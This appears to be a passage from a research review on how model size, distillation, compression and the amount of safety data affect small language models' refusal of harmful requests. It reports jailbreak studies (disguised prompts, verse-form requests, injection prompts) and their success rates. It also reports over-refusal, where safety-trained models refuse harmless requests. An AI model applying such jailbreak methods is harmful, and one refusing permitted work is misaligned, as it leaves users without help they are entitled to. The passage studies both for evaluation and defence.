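The 70-billion-parameter student is a better test because it started from Llama 3.3, which Meta released only in instruction-tuned form. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found it less safe than the original on all four of their tests. Its share of safe responses fell from 52.9 to 46.0 percent on a broad set of prompts based on company policies and government rules, and from 70.4 to 43.2 percent on requests to misuse a system that runs code. It also fell from 27.1 to 22.3 percent on the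 cyberattack test and from 4.0 to 0 percent on the phishing test.

The student also refused harmless requests slightly more often. It fully or partly refused 5.2 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 3.2 percent for the original. The difference is only five prompts, but it is evidence against the idea that the student had merely become more willing to help. Zhou and colleagues also found that when both models gave unsafe answers, the student's were more useful to someone with bad intentions.

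However, this evidence comes from a single large model, and on the Chinese test the same student was safer than the original. No one has separated R1's influence from the effect of heavy training on math and code in general. A researcher could do so by training Llama 3.3 on the same 800,000 requests, with answers written by Llama itself.

How the R1 students reason about harmful requests may be part of the problem. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, whether the 8-billion-parameter student refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B decided more gradually. The paper suggests that a student trained to imitate finished reasoning may learn to write what looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation, much as Sadasivan's small model learned to write "let me reconsider" without reconsidering. The loss is at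 least partly reversible, since Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, improved the balance of safety and reasoning in an R1 student with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Training from scratch or compressing a larger model

A developer who needs a model small enough for a phone can train one from scratch or compress a larger one, either by quantization or by pruning, which sets the less important parameters to zero. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) was an early comparison of these approaches. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested them on very small models in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*. Their tests cover ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but not the refusal of harmful requests, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusal.

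| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobiLlama, 0.5B | 55.8% | 32.3% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| H2O-Danube3, 0.5B | 61.9% | 29.0% | 56.9% | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 65.7% | 27.6% | 62.4% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| SmolLM2, 0.36B | 51.5% | 48.6% | 60.2% | 47.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B, 4-bit (GPTQ method) | 78.6% | 40.4% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |

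The four models trained from scratch averaged 45 to 52 percent, and the quantized 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 64 percent. The comparison is fair in terms of memory, because 1.5 billion parameters take up about 0.75 gigabytes at 4 bits each, while half a billion take up 1 gigabyte at the usual 16 bits. For a developer with a fixed amount of memory, the quantized model was the better choice on these tests.

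Lin and colleagues go further and recommend compressing a reliable large model rather than training a small one, but their results don't establish this as a general rule. The uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 64.9 percent, so the advantage came from having three times as many parameters, and quantization preserved it. Larger models in the same family did worse. Qwen2.5 scored 54.9 percent with 3 billion parameters and 55.2 percent with 7 billion, and quantization changed each score by little more than a point.

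Nearly all of that drop comes from fairness, which fell from 72 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 30 and 28 percent at the two larger sizes. Without fairness, the Qwen models average 52, 63, 63 and 64 percent from smallest to largest, so most of the gain comes between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The fairness score is also hard to interpret, because it can apparently rise as a model breaks down. Pruning half the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with one method doubled its fairness score from 36 to 72 percent, while its ethics score fell from 81 to 60 percent and its robustness score from 72 to 47 percent.

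The effect of the compression method is clearer. For models with at least a billion parameters, quantization to 4 bits never lowered the average by 3 points or more, and sometimes raised it. Pruning usually did more harm, especially in the regular pattern that runs fastest on Nvidia's chips. It lowered Gemma-1.1-7B's average by 8 to 10 points, for example. A quantized model may still refuse less reliably than the original, so a developer would have to test refusal separately.

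Lin and colleagues also distilled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen from the 7-billion-parameter one, using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The student's average rose from 54.9 to 56.5 percent, which they attribute to the more trustworthy teacher. But the teacher averaged only 55.2 percent, and the student beat it on both robustness and fairness, so copying can't explain the whole gain. Fine-tuning the same student on Alpaca without a teacher would show whether the teacher contributed anything.

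## Whether refusal improves with model size

On the ability view, a larger model should judge requests better, while on the recipe view, training should matter more than size. Researchers have compared dozens of models, and they disagree even about whether refusal improves or worsens with size.

### Capability scores and rank correlations

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether scores on safety tests simply rise as models become more capable. They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most:

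$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here *z*<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j*, and the squares of the weights *w*<sub>j</sub> add up to 1. This single number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Qwen1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. Capability doesn't always increase with size, since Falcon 40B scored slightly below Mistral 7B (0.54 against 0.72).

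For each safety test, they ranked the models by capability and again by safety, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. If there are *n* models without ties, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, so a developer could improve on it just by building a more capable model. On three tests of resistance to disguised harmful requests, however, the correlation was between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to attack. If all 26 models took each test, only the −0.43 correlation is clearly more than chance.

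A correlation over a wide range of models may not hold among the small ones. In an invented example, eight models, from smallest to largest, carry out 10, 20, 35, 50, 40, 30, 15 and 5 percent of disguised harmful requests. The rank correlation between size and attack success rate (ASR) is 1 among the four smallest and −1 among the four largest. Over all eight it is −0.19, which on its own would suggest that size hardly matters. The ability view predicts this kind of rise and fall.

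### Among models below 5 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues conducted the largest survey of small models, testing 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They put 70 harmful questions to each model, first plainly and then using eleven kinds of attack. The average attack success rate was above 40 percent in 36 of the models (61.0 percent), and 22 models (37.3 percent) complied with more than half of the questions even without an attack.

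The correlation between size and average ASR was only 0.11, but the average combines opposite trends. On two attacks with long prompts that a model has to understand, ASR rose with size, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. A more capable small model is more likely to recognize an obviously harmful request, but also more likely to follow a complicated one. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, carried out fewer plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.71) but complied more often with an attack spread over several turns of conversation (0.54).

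Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences between developers. The table shows the survey's results for individual models, averaged over the eleven attacks.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | ASR, plain requests | ASR, eleven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 0.135 → 1.7 | 49% → 71% | 34% → 57% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 → 1 | 13% → 23% | 21% → 40% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 → 3 | 21% → 27% | 30% → 40% |
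| PhoneLM | 0.5 → 1.5 | 56% → 34% | 40% → 46% |
| H2O-Danube3 | 0.5 → 4 | 63% → 49% | 50% → 54% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 → 4 | 36% → 23% | 46% → 42% |
| Qwen3 | 4 → 14 | 23% → 20% | 42% → 42% |
| StableLM 2 | 1.6 → 12 | 76% → 19% | 67% → 54% |

Below 5 billion parameters, the larger model in each family was usually easier to attack, except in Qwen3. On plain requests, the larger model did worse in three families and better in three. With only 70 questions, though, a difference of less than about 15 points could be chance. StableLM's 12-billion-parameter model was much better than the smaller one at refusing plain requests, but more than half of the attacks on it still succeeded.

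Training explains some of the differences between models that size doesn't. Models trained on more text tended to carry out fewer plain requests (a correlation of −0.49), but they did no better against the more advanced attacks. Even for plain requests, the amount of text can't be the only factor. Phi-3-mini trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and carried out 14 percent of them, while Llama-3.2-3B trained on 9 trillion and carried out 27 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the choice of text matters more than the amount, but the two models also had different safety training.

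The evidence on preference training is better, because some developers released a model both before and after that stage. The two versions have the same size and the same earlier training.

| Model | ASR, plain requests, before → after | ASR, eleven attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 19% → 46% | 44% → 62% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61% → 60% | 53% → 63% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41% → 51% | 57% → 64% |

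Preference training raised the average ASR under attack in all three pairs, by 7 to 18 points. The models often began with a refusal and then complied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be preference data with too few harmful requests. Preference training does not have to make a model less safe, as shown by Phi-3, whose developers included safety examples in the preference data.

Another comparison at a fixed size shows a larger effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 averaged an ASR of 29 percent over all twelve tests. Two other students of that size, distilled from the same family of teachers using examples of reasoning about safety, averaged 7 and 2 percent. No change of size in the table above brings the ASR under attack close to that low, although a model can also reach 2 percent by refusing nearly everything.

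The smaller study by Yi and colleagues shows the same split between plain and disguised requests, although it concludes that security degrades as models shrink. Its three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, carried out 7.9, 1.3 and 0.8 percent of plain harmful requests, but 34, 42 and 50 percent of disguised ones. Across all 13 small models, the rank correlation between size and ASR is about −0.4 for plain requests and 0.1 for disguised ones, but neither figure is reliable with so few models. The study's conclusion rests more on the difference between the small models, whose ASR under attack averaged 31 percent, and the three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which averaged 25 percent.

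Differences between developers were much larger. Among three models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 carried out 2 percent of the plain requests in that study, MiniCPM 15 percent and TinyLlama 64 percent.

### From half a billion to 671 billion parameters

The strongest evidence that refusal improves with size comes from a study that includes much larger models. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside jailbreak prompts that others had published. The table leaves out two Google models of undisclosed size. Its last two columns show how many replies to the disguised requests were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, and the ASR after subtracting all of those replies.

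| Model | Parameters (billions) | ASR, plain | ASR, disguised | Unclear replies | Disguised ASR minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% | 15.3% |
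| Gemma 2 | 2 | 16.8% | 65.2% | 21.6% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% | 16.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 1.8% | 12.0% | 0.8% | 11.2% |

In both families ASR falls steeply with size. The disguises also seem to affect small models far more, since they add 59.0 points to the ASR of the smallest Qwen and only 10.8 to that of the largest. But percentage points are a poor way to compare models that start from such different levels. Pal therefore uses the change in log-odds:

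$$s = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the ASR for plain requests and *p*<sub>2</sub> the ASR for disguised ones. For the smallest Qwen, the odds of success are 0.118/0.882 = 0.134 for a plain request and 0.708/0.292 = 2.42 for a disguised one. The disguise multiplies the odds by 18.1, and the natural logarithm of 18.1 is 2.90. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the odds go from 0.0183 to 0.144, a factor of 7.9, which gives a shift of 2.06.

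On this scale the two models are much closer, and all twelve have shifts between 1.7 and 2.9. The small models end up far more vulnerable mainly because they were already more vulnerable to plain requests. Testing with plain requests therefore ranks the models almost correctly (the two rankings correlate at 0.96) but greatly understates how often any of them will fail.

Even the remaining difference in shifts may come from errors by the judge, a language model that decides which replies count as harmful. Suppose it catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. The largest Qwen's true ASR on plain requests would then be 0.9 percent instead of the measured 1.8. Its shift would rise from 2.06 to 2.80, while the smallest Qwen's would rise from 2.90 to 3.27, narrowing the gap between them from 0.84 to 0.47. With the same correction for every model, the average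 gap between Pal's smaller and larger models falls from 0.33 to 0.03. These error rates are assumptions, but the calculation shows that the study has no strong evidence that disguises work especially well on small models.

The fall in ASR with size is harder to dismiss, although the models differed in more than size. Pal ran the models of up to 7 billion parameters locally, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and reached the larger ones through hosting services, which may add their own filters. Token selection also differed, with the local Qwen and Llama models sampling among likely tokens, Phi-3.5-mini always taking the most likely one, and the hosted models using whatever settings their providers had chosen. Compression probably isn't the main problem, because Wang and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both found that quantized Qwen2.5 models were about as resistant as the originals or slightly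 more so, though their compression methods were different from Pal's.

The judge also agreed less with a human reviewer on the weaker models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91 for the largest Qwen and 0.71 for the smallest. The larger models remain well ahead even when every unclear reply is subtracted, a harsh correction that assumes the judge wrongly counted all of them as successes.

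But the correction greatly shrinks the differences among the local models, which hosting can't explain. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lowers Qwen's ASR from 70.8 to 51.2 percent before the correction, but only from 39.7 to 38.9 percent after it. Between 1 and 3 billion parameters, Llama's ASR falls by 12 points before the correction and 4.5 points after it. Nearly all the reliable improvement therefore comes between 7 and about 70 billion parameters, which is also where Pal switched from local to hosted models. Running the same model both locally and hosted would show how much the switch contributed.

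Phi-3.5-mini is the main exception to the trend. With 3.8 billion parameters, it had less than half the ASR of Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma-2-2B. Pal writes that this lead disappears when unclear replies are subtracted, but Phi-3.5-mini's ASR is then still 16 percent, against 36 and 44 percent for the other two. The decoding rule is a stronger reason to doubt the lead. When Wang and colleagues made every model choose its most likely token, the average ASR over their eleven attacks was 38 percent for Phi-3.5-mini, 40 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and 41 percent for Gemma-2-2B. Their attacks also differed from Pal's, so decoding may not explain the whole change, but a lead that depends this much on the test is weak evidence for a better recipe.

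Pal also measured how far apart the internal activations of Phi-3.5-mini and the smallest Qwen were when they refused and when they complied. Disguising the requests reduced the separation from 6.8 to 4.0 standard deviations in Phi-3.5-mini, and from 1.6 to 0.4 in Qwen, where the two cases became almost indistinguishable. Phi-3.5-mini is more than seven times as large as the small Qwen, so the comparison can't show whether size or training preserved its separation.

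### Findings of no effect, or the opposite one

The idea that size makes no difference goes back at least to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 33 models and defenses with 18 kinds of attack and concluded that "robustness is independent of model size". Its model families had 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the finding does not cover small models. It conflicts with Pal's results above 7 billion parameters, perhaps because many of the *HarmBench* attacks were tailored to a model by repeated trial, while Pal used fixed prompts. A model might learn to recognize a published prompt and still comply with a new one.

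Mazeika and colleagues also found that ASR could change by up to 30 percent depending on how much text a model generated for evaluation. They set the limit at 512 tokens and had every model choose the most likely token at each step. In studies that don't fix both settings, software differences may look like differences in caution.

A more recent study provides only weak evidence that size has no effect. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate. They conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, because the correlation is not statistically significant. With only seven models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

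Their study is more useful as a warning about how attack success is measured. A simple program that looked for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 17 percent for Llama-3-8B and 41 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model judged the content of the same replies, the rates were 17 and 18 percent. The program had missed many of the newer model's refusals because they contained curly apostrophes.

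Some researchers have found that larger models are easier to attack. According to Pal's summary of earlier work, *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one automated attack succeeded on about 33 percent of requests to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and 55 percent of requests to the 32-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on the same examples, so their training differs less than that of most models, although they started from different base models. But on plain risky questions in Chinese, the smallest distilled model gave harmful answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. Both results fit the pattern among small models, in which greater ability helps a model recognize openly harmful requests but also helps it follow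 disguised ones.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, found a similar reversal with harmful requests written as verse. Of 20 poems, GPT-5 gave a harmful answer to two, GPT-5 mini to one and GPT-5 nano to none. They describe this as a "scale paradox" in which smaller models resist better. Differences of one or two poems prove little, but they also turned 1,200 ordinary harmful requests into verse, which allows a better comparison:

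| Smaller → larger model | ASR, prose | ASR, verse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano → GPT-5 | 0.8% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.3% → 2.0% | 0.6% → 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → Pro | 8.7% → 10.2% | 64.8% → 66.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B → 120B | 3.9% → 0.8% | 23.3% → 8.9% |
| Qwen3 32B → Max | 9.7% → 2.9% | 69.1% → 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout → Maverick | 11.5% → 5.1% | 49.6% → 43.4% |

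The smaller model was safer in three pairs and the larger in the other three, so the paradox does not hold generally. Safety differs far more between developers than between models from the same developer. None of these models is known to have fewer than 5 billion parameters, and most of their sizes are not public.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may fail to understand a request written as a poem, or may refuse any request that looks strange. They tested neither idea; doing so would have required harmless requests in verse.

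### Incapacity that passes for caution

A model that cannot answer at all is trivially safe, and some studies score it as though it had refused. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompts meant to override a model's instructions. Six of the models had a vulnerability rate of 0 percent. In all four families with two sizes, the larger model scored 0 percent and the smaller one between 31 and 71 percent, which looks like strong evidence that refusal improves with size.

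But the scoring counted an empty reply as a safe one, and two of the six models with perfect scores, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often returned nothing. The researchers attribute the empty replies to a safety mechanism that acts before the model writes. A fault in the software or the prompt format would produce the same result, and other tests of Mistral make caution an unlikely explanation. Mistral refused only 4 percent of the harmful prompts in Microsoft's comparison with Phi-3, and Niloy and Rahaman measured an attack success rate of 62 percent against it.

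A second test by Jaiswal and colleagues, with 73 jailbreak prompts, shows the problem more plainly. Qwen3 4B didn't complete any replies, so its score of zero vulnerable replies doesn't measure its judgement. Gemma 3 1B completed 53 replies, of which 49 were vulnerable. That is 92 percent of its completed replies but 67 percent of all the prompts, so even a model that did respond looks safer when the missing replies are included in the total.

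An irrelevant reply, like an empty one, can be mistaken for a refusal. Wang and colleagues had another model rate how relevant each reply was to the harmful request, on a scale from 1 to 3. The model families that seemed to resist complex attacks best, compared with plain requests, gave the least relevant replies. For example, MobiLlama's two models carried out 53 and 64 percent of plain requests but less than 10 percent of those in the multi-turn attack, where they failed to follow the conversation. The survey also found very low attack success rates for requests in languages that the small models had little ability in.

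This kind of safety disappears as models improve, as it did when Qwen3-8B became more fluent in Swahili. Phi-3-mini comes in two versions of the same size, with context windows of about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Attacks with long prompts succeeded about 15 percent more often on the 128,000-token version.

Pal's unclear replies can cause the opposite mistake. If a judge counts a muddled answer as harmful because of a few alarming fragments, a small model's incapacity makes it look worse than it is. Researchers therefore need to report such replies separately, as Pal did.

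### Whether size or recipe explains more

Four of these studies included both Llama 3.2 models, so their results show how much the answer depends on the test.

| Study | ASR, plain requests, 1B → 3B | ASR, disguised requests, 1B → 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 21% → 27% | 30% → 40% |
| Yi and colleagues | 2% → 5% | 7% → 24% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, jailbreak prompts, completed replies only | not tested | 17% → 69% |
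| Pal | 16% → 11% | 66% → 54% |

In three of the four studies, the larger model complied with disguised requests more often. Pal is the exception, but more than half of the difference there disappears when the unclear replies are excluded. Meta gave the two models similar safety training, so the results are reasonable evidence that making a very small model somewhat larger can make it easier to misuse.

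Below 5 billion parameters, the training recipe explains more of the variation in refusal than size does. Models with about a billion parameters differed by up to 62 points on the same plain requests, and examples of reasoning about safety reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average ASR from 29 percent to below 10 percent. Changing the size within a family usually had a smaller effect, and larger models often did worse. The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about recipes, because most of these comparisons are between models whose developers also made many other different choices.

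The case that refusal improves with size is stronger for models ranging from a few billion parameters to 70 billion or more, at least for plain requests and those disguised in well-known ways. But larger models also tend to come from developers who do more safety work, and Pal's larger models were mostly newer or better aligned than the small ones, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

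The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on over-refusal. The surveys by Wang and colleagues, Yi and colleagues, and Pal report no refusal rates for harmless requests that look harmful. Yi and colleagues used XSTest, but only its harmful prompts. The three surveys can therefore show which models comply more often, but not which are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

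Microsoft's XSTest results for its three Phi-3 models come closest to a comparison by size. The smallest model was clearly the worst at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Three models from one developer are too few to establish a general rule.

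## How much safety data a small model needs

Differences in refusal among small models seem to depend more on training than on size, so a developer next has to decide how many safety examples to use. That number could stay fixed as the rest of the training data grows, grow in proportion to it, or depend on how the model behaves in tests. The advice to scale safety data separately from capability data doesn't include a rule for choosing among these options.

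### Counts, shares and targets

If a developer mixes *S* safety examples with *C* capability examples, the safety share is

$$p = \frac{S}{S+C}$$

If a developer mixes 1,200 safety examples with 50,000 capability examples, the safety examples make up 2.3 percent of the mix. With a million capability examples, which is close to the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, that share falls to 0.12 percent. A developer who keeps the count fixed still uses 1,200 safety examples, while one who keeps the share fixed needs 24,000. A third developer might set a target, such as an attack success rate (ASR) and an over-refusal rate both below 10 percent, and add safety examples until the model meets it. The number needed may then differ between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. There may also be no number that works, if over-refusal rises past 10 percent before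 ASR falls below it.

A simplified calculation shows when each rule would be right. Suppose each safety example pushes the model towards caution by an amount *g*, and each capability example pushes it back by *h*, because it is one more example of doing what the user asks. If the model needs a total push of *D*, then

$$gS - hC = D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = \frac{D}{g} + \frac{h}{g}\,C$$

If capability data don't weaken caution, *h* is zero and the developer needs a fixed number of safety examples. If they weaken it a lot, the second term dominates and the developer needs close to a fixed share of safety examples in the training data. With *D*/*g* at 1,000 and *h*/*g* at 0.004, the model needs 1,200 safety examples for 50,000 capability examples and 5,000 for a million. Real training is less regular, because an example changes the model less once the model has learned it.

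Counting examples is also a rough way to measure safety data, because training usually averages the loss over tokens. If 1,200 refusals have 50 tokens each and 50,000 worked solutions have 500 each, the refusals are 2.3 percent of the examples but 0.24 percent of the tokens. The proportion of safety data means little when a developer trains on it in a separate stage after the capability data, as many researchers do.

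### Where extra examples stop helping

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 52,000 ordinary instructions, which taught it to be helpful but not to refuse. They then trained it on different numbers of safety examples, each a harmful request with a safe response.

| Safety examples | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused |
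|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

On the 2,000 harmful test prompts, going from 600 to 1,000 safety examples prevented 35 unsafe replies, and going from 1,200 to 1,800 prevented only three more. The changes in over-refusal, measured on 500 prompts, are small enough to be due to chance.

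These results don't establish that 1,000 examples are enough in general. The harmful test prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, and the smallest number of examples tested was 600, so even fewer may have produced most of the improvement. The steady over-refusal rate is also misleading. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on 2,400 safety examples at ten times the learning rate, it refused an average of 56 percent of the harmless prompts in five public tests. Those tests are different and probably harder, but how strongly a developer trains on each example may matter as much as the number of examples.

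The best study of how the amount of safety data affects a small model is *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026). They used direct preference optimization to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of responses, then tested it with about 310 harmful requests, all disguised in the same way. Before training, the model's attack success rate (ASR) was 34.9 percent.

| Pairs | ASR, unfiltered pairs | ASR, filtered pairs |
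|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Every filtered pair has one safe and one unsafe response. In an unfiltered pair, both responses may be safe or both unsafe, so the preferred one teaches less about refusal. Training on the 5,406 filtered pairs improved safety far more than training on the full collection of 63,094. A developer therefore needs to consider what the examples contain when choosing how many to use.

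Guan and colleagues point out that the larger sets also gave the model more training. Each update used 256 pairs and training made two passes through the data, so 100 pairs allowed about two updates and 63,094 allowed nearly 500. The smallest sets may have failed mainly because the model hardly changed. Training on the same 100 pairs for 500 updates would show how much of the benefit comes from new examples.

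Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, found a similar plateau in larger models. They trained four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on each model's own unsafe answers paired with safe answers from other models. Three of the four made most of their gains in the first 2,000 pairs, but Qwen2.5-7B kept improving roughly in proportion to the data. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen2.5-72B after only 1,000 pairs. The amount of safety data a model needs apparently depends heavily on its earlier training, but the researchers could not tell from the two developers' reports which difference in training was responsible.

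Very large amounts of safety data caused over-refusal in some models. With 50,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35 percent of one set of harmless prompts that look harmful and 70 percent of a harder set. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000. These rates come from searching replies for refusal phrases, so they include replies that begin "I'm sorry" and then help.

Other estimates of how much safety data a model needs depend on whether the goal is to start improving safety or to maximize it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues saw harmful responses begin to fall when they added just 100 safety examples to 20,000 general ones. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) puts the minimum for the best safety at 60,000 examples, an amount that made models clearly less helpful.

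A larger safety set can also include worse examples. *MART* (2023) varied the size of its safety set by raising or lowering the quality score that an example needed. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of examples, because each larger set included weaker ones.

### Harmless examples that look harmful

Training only on harmful requests doesn't teach a model to distinguish them from harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested this by training the 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of 2,400 examples. The table gives average results on public tests.

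| Training examples | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful | 2.1% | 56.5% | 58.6 |
| 2,400 harmless that look harmful | 27.4% | 18.1% | 45.5 |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% | 32.1 |

The mixed set gave the best judgement by a wide margin with no more data. Its harmless examples were difficult. A language model took harmless prompts that already looked harmful, rewrote them until a safety filter flagged them, and then checked that they were still harmless. One of the five over-refusal tests comes from the work that inspired this method, which may have helped the mixed set's results a little.

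A comparison with larger datasets supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on random samples of 2,400 examples from each of three existing safety datasets, then on the full datasets. Two of the datasets, with 19,000 and 26,000 examples, contain no harmless requests. Using all of either one changed the sum of the error rates by about 3 points or less, sometimes increasing it. The third, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples and includes harmless requests. Using all of it lowered the sum from 54.6 to 39.3 for the Llama model and from 43.4 to 38.6 for the Qwen model. Both models still did better when trained on the 1,200 examples of each kind.

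Different kinds of harmful request also need their own examples. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, adding openly harmful requests to the training data at first improved results on both open and implicit harm. Adding more kept improving results on open harm but brought no significant improvement on implicit harm. A developer who tested only openly harmful requests would miss this.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports another case in which added examples made a model more helpful while keeping it safe. The researchers kept 10,000 safety pairs and added up to 5,000 synthetic pairs whose prompts combine several intentions. The share of harmless responses stayed above 97 percent, while the model's win rate for helpfulness rose to as much as 73 percent.

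### How capability data weaken safety training

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early test of adding safety data to a very large training mix. Meta trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 percent of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up between zero and about 10 percent of the mix. With more safety data, safety scores improved greatly and average helpfulness stayed level, although Meta scored both with its own reward models.

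The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Even with all the safety data, it refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts, but it refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Average helpfulness did not reflect this problem. Because the capability data stayed the same, the number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

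In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the safety data at 4,000 examples and increased the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, which lowered the safety share from 50 to 17 percent. As the general data increased, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost less of their general ability but gained less safety from the same 4,000 examples.

The detailed results also cover Mistral-7B and compare training on the safety examples alone with training on the same examples plus 12,000 general ones. The attack success rate (ASR) in these results is for WildJailbreak, a test of disguised requests.

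| Model | ASR: before / safety only / mixed | MMLU: before / safety only / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% / 0.1% / 16.3% | 70.4% / 67.2% / 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% / 0.1% / 15.3% | 54.5% / 9.3% / 63.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% / 0.0% / 29.4% | 56.8% / 6.3% / 55.5% |

Two of the models trained on safety data alone scored below 10 percent on MMLU. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because random guessing would score about 25 percent. Mou and colleagues looked at the replies and found that these models often refused harmless requests. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge from safety training is therefore over-refusal, and an ASR near zero is not a good result if the model also refuses to answer exam questions.

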